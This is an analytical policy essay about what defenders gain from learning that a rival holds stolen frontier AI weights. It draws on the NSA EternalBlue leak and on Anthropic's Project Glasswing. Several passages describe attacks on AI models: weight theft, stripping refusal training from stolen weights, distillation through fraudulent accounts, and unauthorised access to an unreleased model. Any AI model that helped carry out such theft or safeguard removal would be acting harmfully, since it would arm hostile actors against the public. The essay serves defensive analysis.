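# What defenders gain from knowing that a rival holds stolen frontier AI weights

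## The decision problem: when knowing is better than assuming

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model. The companies that build the strongest models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Security researchers have warned for several years that a foreign government could copy a frontier model's weights. Many planners now advise governments and developers to act as though this has already happened.

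That advice leaves open how much a defender would gain by finding out whether a particular rival holds the weights and is running them, instead of assuming so. Sometimes the gain is large. But the defender gains nothing if it would have taken the same steps anyway, or if acting on the discovery would do more harm than good.

### What a thief gets

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April 2026 that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes smuggling them out difficult but possible (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who succeeds gets the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can also modify the model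 and build on it.

Modification matters because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and surround them with filters, and these protections no longer hold once the weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how people strip safeguards from models whose weights are public by retraining them on harmful examples or deleting the parts of the code that block harmful uses. A thief could do the same to a stronger model. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, ranks the loss of these protections well above the loss of expensive intellectual property.

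Nobody has documented a case of a rival state using a stolen frontier model, so accounts of what one would do with it are conjecture. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece about China, lists the usual possibilities. Chinese hackers could use a stolen model to write malware that evades detection or to find unreported software flaws, and the armed forces could adopt it too. The piece's main concern is unreleased models that developers use internally, because some of these assist AI research, so a rival could use them to develop its next generation faster. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the possible damage at years of lost lead.

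All of this requires chips. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard statement of the concern, by the American research organisation RAND, names only two things a thief needs besides the file: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the price of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, a thief who wants help with one hacking operation hardly needs to think about hardware.

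Theft may save relatively little for a rival that wants to use the model on a large scale. Developers have increasingly improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines how this affects theft. In one scenario, the computing used for training levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computing used for answering grows a hundredfold. The thief would then save only the training cost, which falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve, and would still have to pay to run the model. Running it on the scale of a leading company would cost far more than the owner spent on training it.

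The assumption about training is a strong one, and a spy agency does not have millions of customers to serve, but the point about scale holds without that assumption. A rival with the weights but few chips can run some cyber operations, but not a large automated research programme. The Cipher Brief suggests that the thief could get round the shortage by using the stolen model to train a smaller, cheaper one and running that instead. Chips therefore limit a thief less than a simple count of them would suggest, and a defender who learns of a theft still has to work out what the rival can do with the stolen model.

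### Access, distillation, possession and use

Public discussion runs together four different findings about a rival and a model, and each calls for a different response.

Access means that someone can send the model questions through its developer's own systems. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat group reached Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located, according to AllSides' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that anyone copied the weights, so "leaked" is the wrong word. The group could use the model only while Anthropic's systems let it in.

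Lindner, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), drew a much larger conclusion from the same episode, saying that if a random online forum had got in, then "it's already been breached by China". He may be right, but his inference moves from hobbyists to a state, and from access to something worse, without evidence for either step.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission acquires some of the original's abilities but none of its weights. Toner insists that distillation cannot steal a whole model and can only speed up or replace certain stages in building another one. Others use the term differently. RAND took "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights as its subject and so listed distillation among the ways to attack them, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US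 Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) treated it as a means of partly reconstructing a model's weights. Toner's distinction is more useful for deciding how to respond, because companies protect their weights with insider-threat programmes and network security, which distillation bypasses, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out. A government that responded to a distillation campaign by tightening security around the weights would have mistaken it for weight theft.

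A rival possesses a model if it has a working copy of the weights, and uses the model if it runs that copy for some purpose. It can possess a model but make little use of it, because it lacks chips or prefers to study the model. When a rival does use a model, it is hard to tell from outside which one. A wave of skilful cyberattacks may come from a stolen American model, a good domestic one, or talented people. If the rival is using the stolen model for AI research inside its own data centres, the only sign visible from abroad may be slightly faster progress than expected.

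A developer can also see more of what a rival is doing when the rival only has access to its model than when the rival possesses the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company caught three Chinese companies distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic used technical data attached to the requests to trace one campaign to MiniMax while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. With this kind of visibility, a developer knows roughly who is asking, what they want and when their interest shifts, and it can close the accounts.

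Had MiniMax held the weights, Anthropic would have seen none of this. The questions would have gone to machines in China, and there would have been no accounts to close. A developer also cannot repair a copy that it does not host. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models whose weights are public, which the developer cannot recall and cannot make anyone update with a fix. Theft thus removes the developer's ability to see how people use the model and to stop them. That leaves traditional intelligence from agents, intercepts and break-ins on the rival's side, which is expensive to collect and easy to lose.

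### What the public record holds

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of a rival stealing a frontier model's weights. None appears to have come to light since, as of early December 2026, though that is based on news coverage rather than a review as thorough as theirs.

Toner's April 2026 list of thefts from AI companies includes methods, chip designs and data, but no weights. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal message channels and extracted details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers. The nearest thing to a China-linked case in 2026 was suspected access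 to a model. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* relayed a Semafor report that White House officials feared a group with ties to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House did not confirm the report.

Weights have also leaked onto the open internet. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The developer can detect a public leak because everyone can see it. Detection is harder when a rival keeps the copy to itself.

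The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, and many of the security specialists said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft has occurred, and a 10% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, the absence of a confirmed case should lower their estimate to about 47%. A sceptic may still doubt that a theft has occurred, but the lack of a confirmed case adds little support for that doubt.

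### The case for assuming theft

The advice to assume the worst rests on how hard the weights are to protect. RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack them, in nine categories that range from unpatched software through bribery to military takeover, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority somewhere in the real world. It defined five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable states. AI Frontiers describes such attackers as organisations of a thousand people or more, with years to spend and the ability to recruit insiders and tamper with hardware at the same time. Developers sell their models over the internet, but the RAND study's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still counted protection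 against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

RAND recommended protecting the weights better. It called planning for the aftermath of a theft important but left it outside the study. The assume-theft policy is one approach to that planning. Under it, defenders would choose their measures as if the weights had already been stolen, without waiting for evidence.

For many measures, assuming theft is plainly right. If a precaution leaves a defender 2 units worse off when there has been no theft and 10 units better off when there has, it is worth taking once the probability of theft passes 2 in 12, or about 17%. Few people who have read RAND's list would put the probability below that for every frontier model and every capable rival. Using one's own best model to find and patch flaws in widely used software is a measure of this sort, since the patches also help against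 attackers who stole nothing. Acting on a standing assumption also reveals nothing about what the defender knows, because it would have acted the same way without knowing of a theft.

Some measures do serious harm if the assumption of theft is false. A government might withdraw a model from its customers, cut a country off from chips, or sabotage a data centre. It would be reckless to take such measures against a rival because of a general belief that secrets leak, since that belief does not identify the rival or the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policy as a whole, which they call the evidence dilemma. Those who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Evidence about the risks of AI in general is slow to arrive, but evidence of a concealed theft may never arrive unless somebody looks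 for it. Defenders therefore have to decide how much the search is worth.

### What a signal is worth

Decision theorists have a precise way to put this. The value of information is the expected result of choosing the best action after each possible signal, minus the expected result of the best action chosen without any signal. If results take the form of losses, so that smaller is better, the subtraction runs the other way:

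value = (expected loss of the best action without the signal) − (expected loss when one picks the best action after each signal)

A signal therefore has no value if it would never change what the defender does. Even an accurate, secret and alarming report is worth nothing to a defender who would carry on as before.

An invented example will fix the idea. A government has two options. The default response consists of ordinary precautions: patching, tighter access, closer watching. The strong response is some emergency measure that disrupts commerce or provokes the rival. The losses, in arbitrary units, are these:

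| | Theft is real | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Default response | 40 | 10 |
| Strong response | 25 | 50 |

Even the strong response loses 25 when the theft is real, because nothing brings the file back. If there has been no theft, it does a lot of damage for no benefit.

Which option is better depends on the probability of theft. If no theft has occurred, choosing the strong response over the default raises the loss by 40, from 10 to 50. If theft has occurred, keeping to the default instead raises the loss by 15, from 25 to 40. The two options therefore break even when the probability of theft is 40/(40 + 15), or about 73%, which is the action threshold. Below it, the government should keep to the default, even if it thinks theft is more likely than not.

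If the government puts the probability of theft at 60%, the default has an expected loss of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 and the strong response has an expected loss of 35, so it chooses the default. With perfect knowledge, it would make the strong response when the theft is real and keep to the default when it is not, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19. Certainty is therefore worth 28 − 19 = 9 units, which is the most that any source on this question can be worth to this government.

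Real sources make mistakes. Take one that reports 80% of actual thefts and also raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there was none. Four things can happen:

| | Probability | Response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, and the source reports it | 48% | Strong | 25 |
| Theft, and the source misses it | 12% | Default | 40 |
| No theft, and the source raises a false alarm | 4% | Strong | 50 |
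| No theft, and no report | 36% | Default | 10 |

A report raises the probability of theft from 60% to 92%, well above the threshold. If there is no report, the probability falls to 25%. The expected loss with the source is 22.4, so the source is worth 5.6, a little over three fifths of the value of perfect knowledge.

So far we have assumed that acting on a report has no drawbacks, but in espionage it usually has some. If the government does something that only a well-placed informant could explain, the rival will look for the informant. Intelligence agencies therefore try to protect their "sources and methods", the people, intercepts and techniques behind their reports. Suppose the source's future reports are worth 8 units and the strong response always exposes it. The government receives a report, and therefore loses the source, 52% of the time, an average loss of 4.16 units. This reduces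 the net gain from 5.6 to 1.44, about a quarter of what it was.

A somewhat less accurate source is worth nothing. If the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, a report raises the probability of theft only to 80%. That is still above the old threshold of 73%, and the source would be worth 2.4 if the government could act without losing it. But losing the source makes the strong response worse by 8 whether or not the weights were stolen, which raises the threshold to 87%, so the government should not act on the report.

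Zero is also an optimistic figure, because it assumes that the government can choose not to act on the report. The textbook result that free information cannot hurt depends on the same assumption. But a president who has just heard that a rival holds the country's most powerful AI model may find inaction politically impossible, or may not want it. If the government acts on every report from this poorer source, it gains 2.4 units on average but loses 4.8 in burned sources, which leaves it 2.4 units worse off than if it had never recruited anyone.

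At a starting probability of 90%, which is closer to what the advocates of assuming theft have in mind, the strong response has an expected loss of 27.5 against 37 for the default, so the government chooses it without any report. Further evidence of theft would not change that choice, so information can help only by ruling theft out, which would spare the government an unnecessary emergency. Perfect knowledge is worth 4 units here. The better of the two sources, with its 10% of false alarms, is worth just 0.9 even if using it is free, because it misses one theft in five. When it reports nothing, the probability falls only to 67%, barely below the threshold for the strong response. Above a starting probability of about 92%, even the absence of a report would not change the choice, and below 25% a report would not change it either. Intelligence is therefore most useful to people who are still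 undecided. A planner who is already sure of the theft should want a different kind of source from the usual one, one that can show that the rival does not have the weights.

People who agree on how likely theft is may therefore still disagree about whether to assume it, because they estimate the losses differently. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* compares the theft of weights to the Nazis obtaining a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Someone who takes that comparison seriously would put the loss from a neglected theft much higher than 40. If the loss is 100, the action threshold drops from 73% to 35%, and the government that puts the probability of theft at 60% should make the strong response immediately. Someone who thinks the rival has too few chips to do much with the weights would expect a strong response to save less. If it saves only 5 units instead of 15, the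 threshold rises to 89%.

These figures are invented, and a real government would struggle to find better ones. Nobody can measure how often a source detects the theft of frontier weights, because the public record contains no confirmed theft to test it on. But governments have had to decide what to do about stolen weapons, codes and designs, and the outcomes are sometimes known. For those cases, we can at least ask what governments relied on in place of each number.

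### Four questions for each case

The first question is which action changed, because information that changed no action had no value. Greater concern among officials does not count. The answer has to be something that a government or developer did, or stopped doing, and would not have if it had only assumed that the rival held the weights.

The harm done by a false alarm, which in the example is the gap between 50 and 10, affects the threshold more than any other number. It varies widely: a company that patches a flaw it wrongly believes was stolen loses some engineers' time, while a state that sabotages a rival over a theft that never happened may start a war.

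Acting on intelligence can expose its source. Sometimes a government can avoid this by inventing another explanation for its actions, or the source has already stopped producing information. In other cases it has to choose between using what it knows and protecting the source. If it protects the source by not acting, outsiders can't distinguish it from a government that knew nothing.

The arithmetic above leaves out the effect of disclosure because it treats the government as a single actor that both learns of a theft and responds to it. With AI, different bodies usually do the learning and the responding. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and The Cipher Brief recommends that American agencies pass such intelligence to the companies quickly, through both secret and open channels. An agency that learns of a theft but can't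 respond to it has to tell someone else. It can warn one company privately or accuse the rival publicly. A public accusation may bring in allies, but it also shows the rival what the agency knows. Whether the people who heard the warning could act on it is documented in some cases and guesswork in others.

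## The NSA's stolen hacking tools, 2016–2017: a warning that led to a patch

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, usually to make someone else's computer run an intruder's commands. It works until the program's maker writes a fix, or patch, and the computer's owner installs it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the maker does not yet know about it. Exploits, like weights, are files, so a thief can copy one and leave the original in place.

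The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, kept a stock of zero-day exploits. One of its most prized, EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The programming mistake it exploited was trivial, according to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017). Windows incorrectly converted a 32-bit number to a 16-bit one, so an attacker could send more data than the program had made room for and slip in code with it.

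The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, keeping the flaw from Microsoft despite internal concerns. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* relayed a Washington Post report that some officials had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. One employee feared that a target would discover the exploit and use it against the United States, in which case "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

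### What the NSA knew before 2017

In about 2013 an NSA employee or contractor left a set of hacking tools exposed on a remote computer during an operation, and soon admitted the mistake. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reports that the NSA did not warn companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, whose products the tools attacked. It tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, and when they showed no use against American or allied targets, it felt no obligation to tell the companies. Waiting allowed the NSA to keep using the tools itself, and a detection would have shown it whom a rival was spying on.

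Two years later the agency got much firmer evidence from Israeli intelligence, whose hackers had found tools that could only have been the NSA's while inside the network of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company. The NSA investigated and concluded that the Russian government had the tools, as the Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017) recounts. Investigators narrowed the search to an employee who ran Kaspersky's software on his home computer. The newspaper did not name the tools, so EternalBlue may or may not have been among them.

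The known steps that followed targeted Kaspersky rather than software flaws. The FBI briefed large companies on the risks of using Kaspersky's products, and in September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove them. Kaspersky denied improper ties to any government, and its founder pointed out that antivirus software is supposed to collect malware, whoever wrote it. By October 2017 the press had also revealed Israel's break-in.

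On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of stolen NSA tools and posted a free sample. American officials suspected Russia, but nobody has publicly established who the group was. A former senior official told the Washington Post that the exploits' intelligence value had by then "degraded", and that the Obama administration decided the NSA should alert the affected companies. The flaw behind EternalBlue nevertheless went unpatched for another seven months. The most likely explanation is that the NSA did not know exactly what the group had. The Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* reports that NSA analysts had to piece this together from what the group chose to publish.

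In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered dozens more tools for sale and published screenshots of an NSA toolkit for Windows that included EternalBlue. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, interprets the screenshots as notice to the NSA that any flaw in the toolkit could become public at any time. If so, the Shadow Brokers themselves gave away the most useful intelligence in the affair, and the NSA had no source to protect when it acted.

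### From the warning to the patch

Neither the NSA nor Microsoft has given the date of the warning. Officials warned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in "early 2017", according to The New York Times' *N.S.A. Takes Step Toward Protecting World's Computers, Not Just Hacking Them* (2020), and The Register dated the warning to around January. Data inside the patches for older versions of Windows shows that Microsoft built and signed them on 11 and 13 February, in the same week as those for current versions, so the warning must have come before then. The screenshots probably prompted the warning.

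| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers release a first sample of NSA tools |
| January 2017 | They offer Windows tools for sale and show screenshots |
| January or early February | The NSA warns Microsoft |
| Mid-February | Microsoft builds the patches, then cancels its monthly release |
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch as security bulletin MS17-010 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
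| 12 May | The WannaCry worm strikes |
| 27 June | NotPetya strikes |

Microsoft had never before cancelled a monthly release, and it blamed an unspecified last-minute problem.

Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) matched twelve of the leaked exploits against the company's patches. Nine used flaws that Microsoft had fixed before the leak, and the other three did not work on any software version it still supported. Some of the fixes were years old, so the NSA's warning made no difference to those. But EternalBlue and three others relied on flaws that Microsoft fixed only with MS17-010. Without the warning, criminals could have downloaded four working exploits for which no patch existed.

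WannaCry came four weeks after the leak. Microsoft took between five and ten weeks after the warning to release a public patch, although it would presumably have worked faster if the exploit had already been public. Without the warning, owners would therefore have had at best days or weeks to install the patch before the worm arrived, rather than the 59 days they had.

### Why the warning was easy to act on

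Few warnings about theft are as easy to act on as this one. The NSA could tell Microsoft exactly which flaw to fix, and Microsoft could fix it for every supported copy of Windows. Even if the Shadow Brokers had been bluffing, the warning would have done Microsoft and its customers little harm, because the flaw was real and someone else might have found it.

The NSA, however, would have given up one of its best tools for nothing. The United States weighs that loss against public safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours telling the maker about a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in keeping it secret. An agency that finds a new flaw submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation, according to *White House Releases New Charter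 for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. Representatives of several departments then weigh the case, and some of these departments, like the Treasury, have no use for hacking tools but worry about banks. The NSA serves as the secretariat, Inside Privacy notes. The agency claims to share more than 90% of the flaws it finds, but it still keeps the most valuable ones.

Much of this weighing depends on a guess about whether a rival will find the same flaw. Evidence that a rival already has the exploit replaces the guess. Suppose, for illustration, that patching a stolen exploit's flaw prevents nine times as much harm as the exploit is worth to the agency while it remains secret. Telling the vendor is then justified once the chance that a rival has the exploit exceeds 10%. On those figures, the NSA would probably have been justified in calling Cisco as soon as it left its tools on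 a stranger's computer in 2013, without waiting for the sensors.

The damage the NSA suffered from the theft is hard to separate from what it lost by warning Microsoft. Late in 2017 the agency was still replacing much of its arsenal and starting fewer operations, and some veterans had seen projects they had worked on for a decade shut down, the Star-Advertiser reported. Two former employees said the leaks forced the agency to hand its stock of vulnerabilities to Microsoft and close some of its most sensitive counterterrorism operations, according to the NZ Herald's *How Chinese spies got the NSA's hacking tools*, a reprint from the New York Times. Most of this would have happened without any warning. Publication in April would have ended EternalBlue's secrecy anyway, though in January nobody at the agency could be sure that the Shadow Brokers would publish. By warning Microsoft, the NSA lost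 about a month of that secrecy, and only against targets that installed the patch.

### The machines nobody patched

Within weeks of the leak, attackers had planted DoublePulsar, the NSA back door that EternalBlue installs, on more than 200,000 Windows machines. WannaCry, a worm that locked up files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 300,000. There is no count of the computers that lacked the patch on 12 May, but the WannaCry figure is a minimum, since unpatched machines that the worm never reached were not infected.

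WannaCry forced hospitals in Britain to turn patients away, and estimates of its total cost run up to $4 billion. NotPetya, which Russian hackers launched against Ukraine, spread to companies worldwide. It cost FedEx about $300 million and interrupted Merck's supply of a vaccine. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to move between machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. *Why Are the U.S.'s Cyber Secrets Getting Stolen?* (Buchanan, 2019) puts the damage from attacks that the leaks helped enable at more than $10 billion.

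Microsoft's security bulletin, MS17-010, warned of the flaws without explaining what had prompted the warning. It listed them as not used in any exploit, as Ullrich (2017) noticed in *ETERNALBLUE* on the day of the leak, and Microsoft did not say who had reported them. Ullrich's organisation, the security training body SANS, left its public alert level at green because a patch existed. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained that no senior official had told the world how serious the problem was. The Department of Homeland Security did run a campaign in March urging companies to install the patch, Fortune (2017) reported. But an administrator deciding which of the month's updates to test first had no way of knowing that thieves were trying to sell a working exploit for the flaws this one fixed.

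A louder official warning would have carried its own risk, because attackers study patches to work out what they fix and would have known where to start. It would also have come close to revealing that the exploit was the NSA's. Nobody knows how many more owners would have patched. The NSA did take the open approach in January 2020, when no theft had forced it to disclose anything. It reported a flaw in the way Windows checks digital signatures and then publicised its own role.

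Microsoft also withheld patches for Windows XP and other retired versions. They were ready in February, but until WannaCry struck, Microsoft gave them only to customers who paid for extended support. The Register, which uncovered this, conceded that people still running such old systems might well not have installed the patches.

### Buckeye

In May 2019 the security company Symantec published *Buckeye*, a report with evidence that one group had been using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and other researchers identify it as a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with its own exploit tool, which delivered a version of DoublePulsar. An hour later it used the tool on an educational institution in Belgium. Further attacks followed in Hong Kong, Luxembourg, the Philippines and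 Vietnam.

Buckeye's DoublePulsar was newer than the version the Shadow Brokers leaked, and the group never used the NSA software that manages such tools. Symantec therefore thought it most likely that Buckeye had reconstructed the tools from network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. Check Point Research found strong evidence that another Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of a different NSA exploit. Reconstructing a tool from its traffic is like distilling a model, and having the files is like having the weights. With exploits, the distinction hardly matters to the defender, because the same patch works whether the attacker reconstructed the exploit or copied it.

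If the NSA had spotted Buckeye in the spring of 2016, it would have had good reason to warn Microsoft. Its own test for the tools exposed in 2013 was whether anyone used them on American or allied targets, and Buckeye had attacked a target in Belgium, an ally. If Microsoft had worked as fast as it did in 2017, it could have released a patch by June. That patch might not have stopped EternalBlue, because Buckeye used a different flaw in the same file-sharing code, although MS17-010 eventually fixed both. The large gain would have come only if the NSA had also told Microsoft about EternalBlue. Owners would then have had about eleven months to patch before WannaCry instead of two.

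Catching Buckeye's tool in 2016 would also have exposed a second flaw that the tool needed, and Microsoft could have fixed it much sooner. The flaw let the tool read information about the target's memory, and Buckeye apparently found it without the NSA's help. Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019, almost three years after the first known attack.

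Buchanan doubts that different decisions about disclosure would have changed the outcome. In his view, any agency that sends its tools into an opponent's network risks having them captured, and the Chinese have become good at capturing them. This is a persuasive explanation of why the loss was hard to prevent, but it applies less after the loss, because an owner that knows its tools were taken can still ask Microsoft for a patch.

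The hard part was finding out that a rival had the tools. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that Buckeye had used them for two years "without anyone noticing". Symantec saw no American victims, and its researchers suggested that the group either expected Americans to have defences against their own tools or did not want to reveal that it had them. Whether the NSA's sensors were looking for these tools is not public. But sensors on the owner's networks will not detect a rival that avoids those networks, so the lack of detections that reassured the NSA after 2013 was poor evidence that its tools were safe.

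The agency had another way to look, which was to break into hackers' own networks. It had once done this to a Chinese hacking group and found its new tools, their source code and information on its future targets, according to documents that Schneier discusses in *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense*. Similar access could have revealed Buckeye's tool. But a sudden patch for the flaw Buckeye was using might have made the group suspect it was being watched, and the NSA could then have lost that access.

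### One flaw or thousands

A government that learned of stolen weights could not give the kind of warning the NSA gave Microsoft, because EternalBlue exploited one mistake in one program. A stolen model could find flaws in any software the thief chose, including software written after the theft, and which flaws it found would depend on the thief's instructions and chips. The defender can use its own copy of the model to find and patch flaws, as Project Glasswing does without waiting for proof of theft. Some of those flaws will be ones the thief's copy also finds, but nobody can say how many.

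Using a stolen model would also reveal less than using a stolen tool. When Buckeye attacked with an NSA tool, it left traces that Symantec could compare with the NSA's own code. An exploit written by a stolen model would have no such obvious match, and it will stand out less as AI-found flaws become more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

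Knowing about the theft would matter most for flaws that the government itself was keeping secret. The NSA has long justified keeping some of them on the grounds that "nobody but us", or NOBUS, is able to use them. Buchanan thought in 2019 that the NOBUS era was ending, and AI may now be ending it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could reduce the number of usable exploits. Michael Daniel, who as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator ran the process for deciding which flaws to keep, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires a new one.

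If an agency has used a model to find flaws and then learns that a rival holds the same weights, it should expect the rival to find many of the same flaws. Reporting them to software makers to be patched would be the nearest equivalent to the call to Microsoft. A policy of assuming theft would demand a large sacrifice here, because the agency would give up every flaw it had found with the model on a general suspicion. Good evidence that a rival has the weights could justify disclosure where the assumption alone does not. But if that evidence were wrong, the agency would lose a whole class of tools instead of one. Software makers would also have to write hundreds or thousands of patches, and owners would have to install them, though in 2017 some owners had not installed even one patch within 59 days.

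## Project Glasswing: patching without waiting for proof

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave only selected organisations early access, so that they could fix their own products before anyone else had a model as good. Anthropic (2026) named eleven founding members besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations took part at first, and in June *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more. In October the company merged Glasswing with its verification scheme for security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access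 to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, predicts that many companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and concedes that no company yet has safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the programme, rather than theft. In practice, Glasswing still carries out the assume-theft policy, because a patch protects just as well against a stolen Mythos as against an equally capable model that a rival built itself.

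The rival may soon be able to build a comparable model itself. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, puts China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Counting from April, they would match Mythos Preview in November or December 2026. A rival that stole the model in its first week would have gained most of that time, while one that stole it today might gain very little. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang, who used to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, already counts the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM 5.2 among the models with a tremendous ability to find unknown flaws. News of a theft therefore becomes less useful as the stolen model ages, and a government that takes a year to confirm a theft may learn of it too late for it to matter.

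### Found and fixed

Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because companies tend to patch their own products quietly.

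They can check more of what Anthropic did with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The company scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Claude models list candidate flaws, outside security firms try to reproduce them and rate their severity, and the maintainers receive a report and write the fix. Some maintainers ask for the reports without the outside check. The table compares Anthropic's counts from May with those it published in November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed some of the May counts to a security mailing list.

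| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

By November, 4,458 reports had no known patch. Maintainers had fixed about 23 flaws a week since May, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The wait is probably shorter, because some reports will turn out to be wrong and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers never announced.

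In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average leaves out unpatched flaws, and maintainers had then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. Several maintainers asked it to slow down. Businesses that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used another of the company's models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

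Critics read the figures as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. The higher figure better measures what Glasswing has fixed, but it still supports the complaint that far more vulnerabilities have been found than fixed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already objected in June that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details.

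The quality of the reports is also disputed. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms also reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings and upheld one, a minor flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports curl published, the project rejected 19, accepted six as minor and had yet to judge nine.

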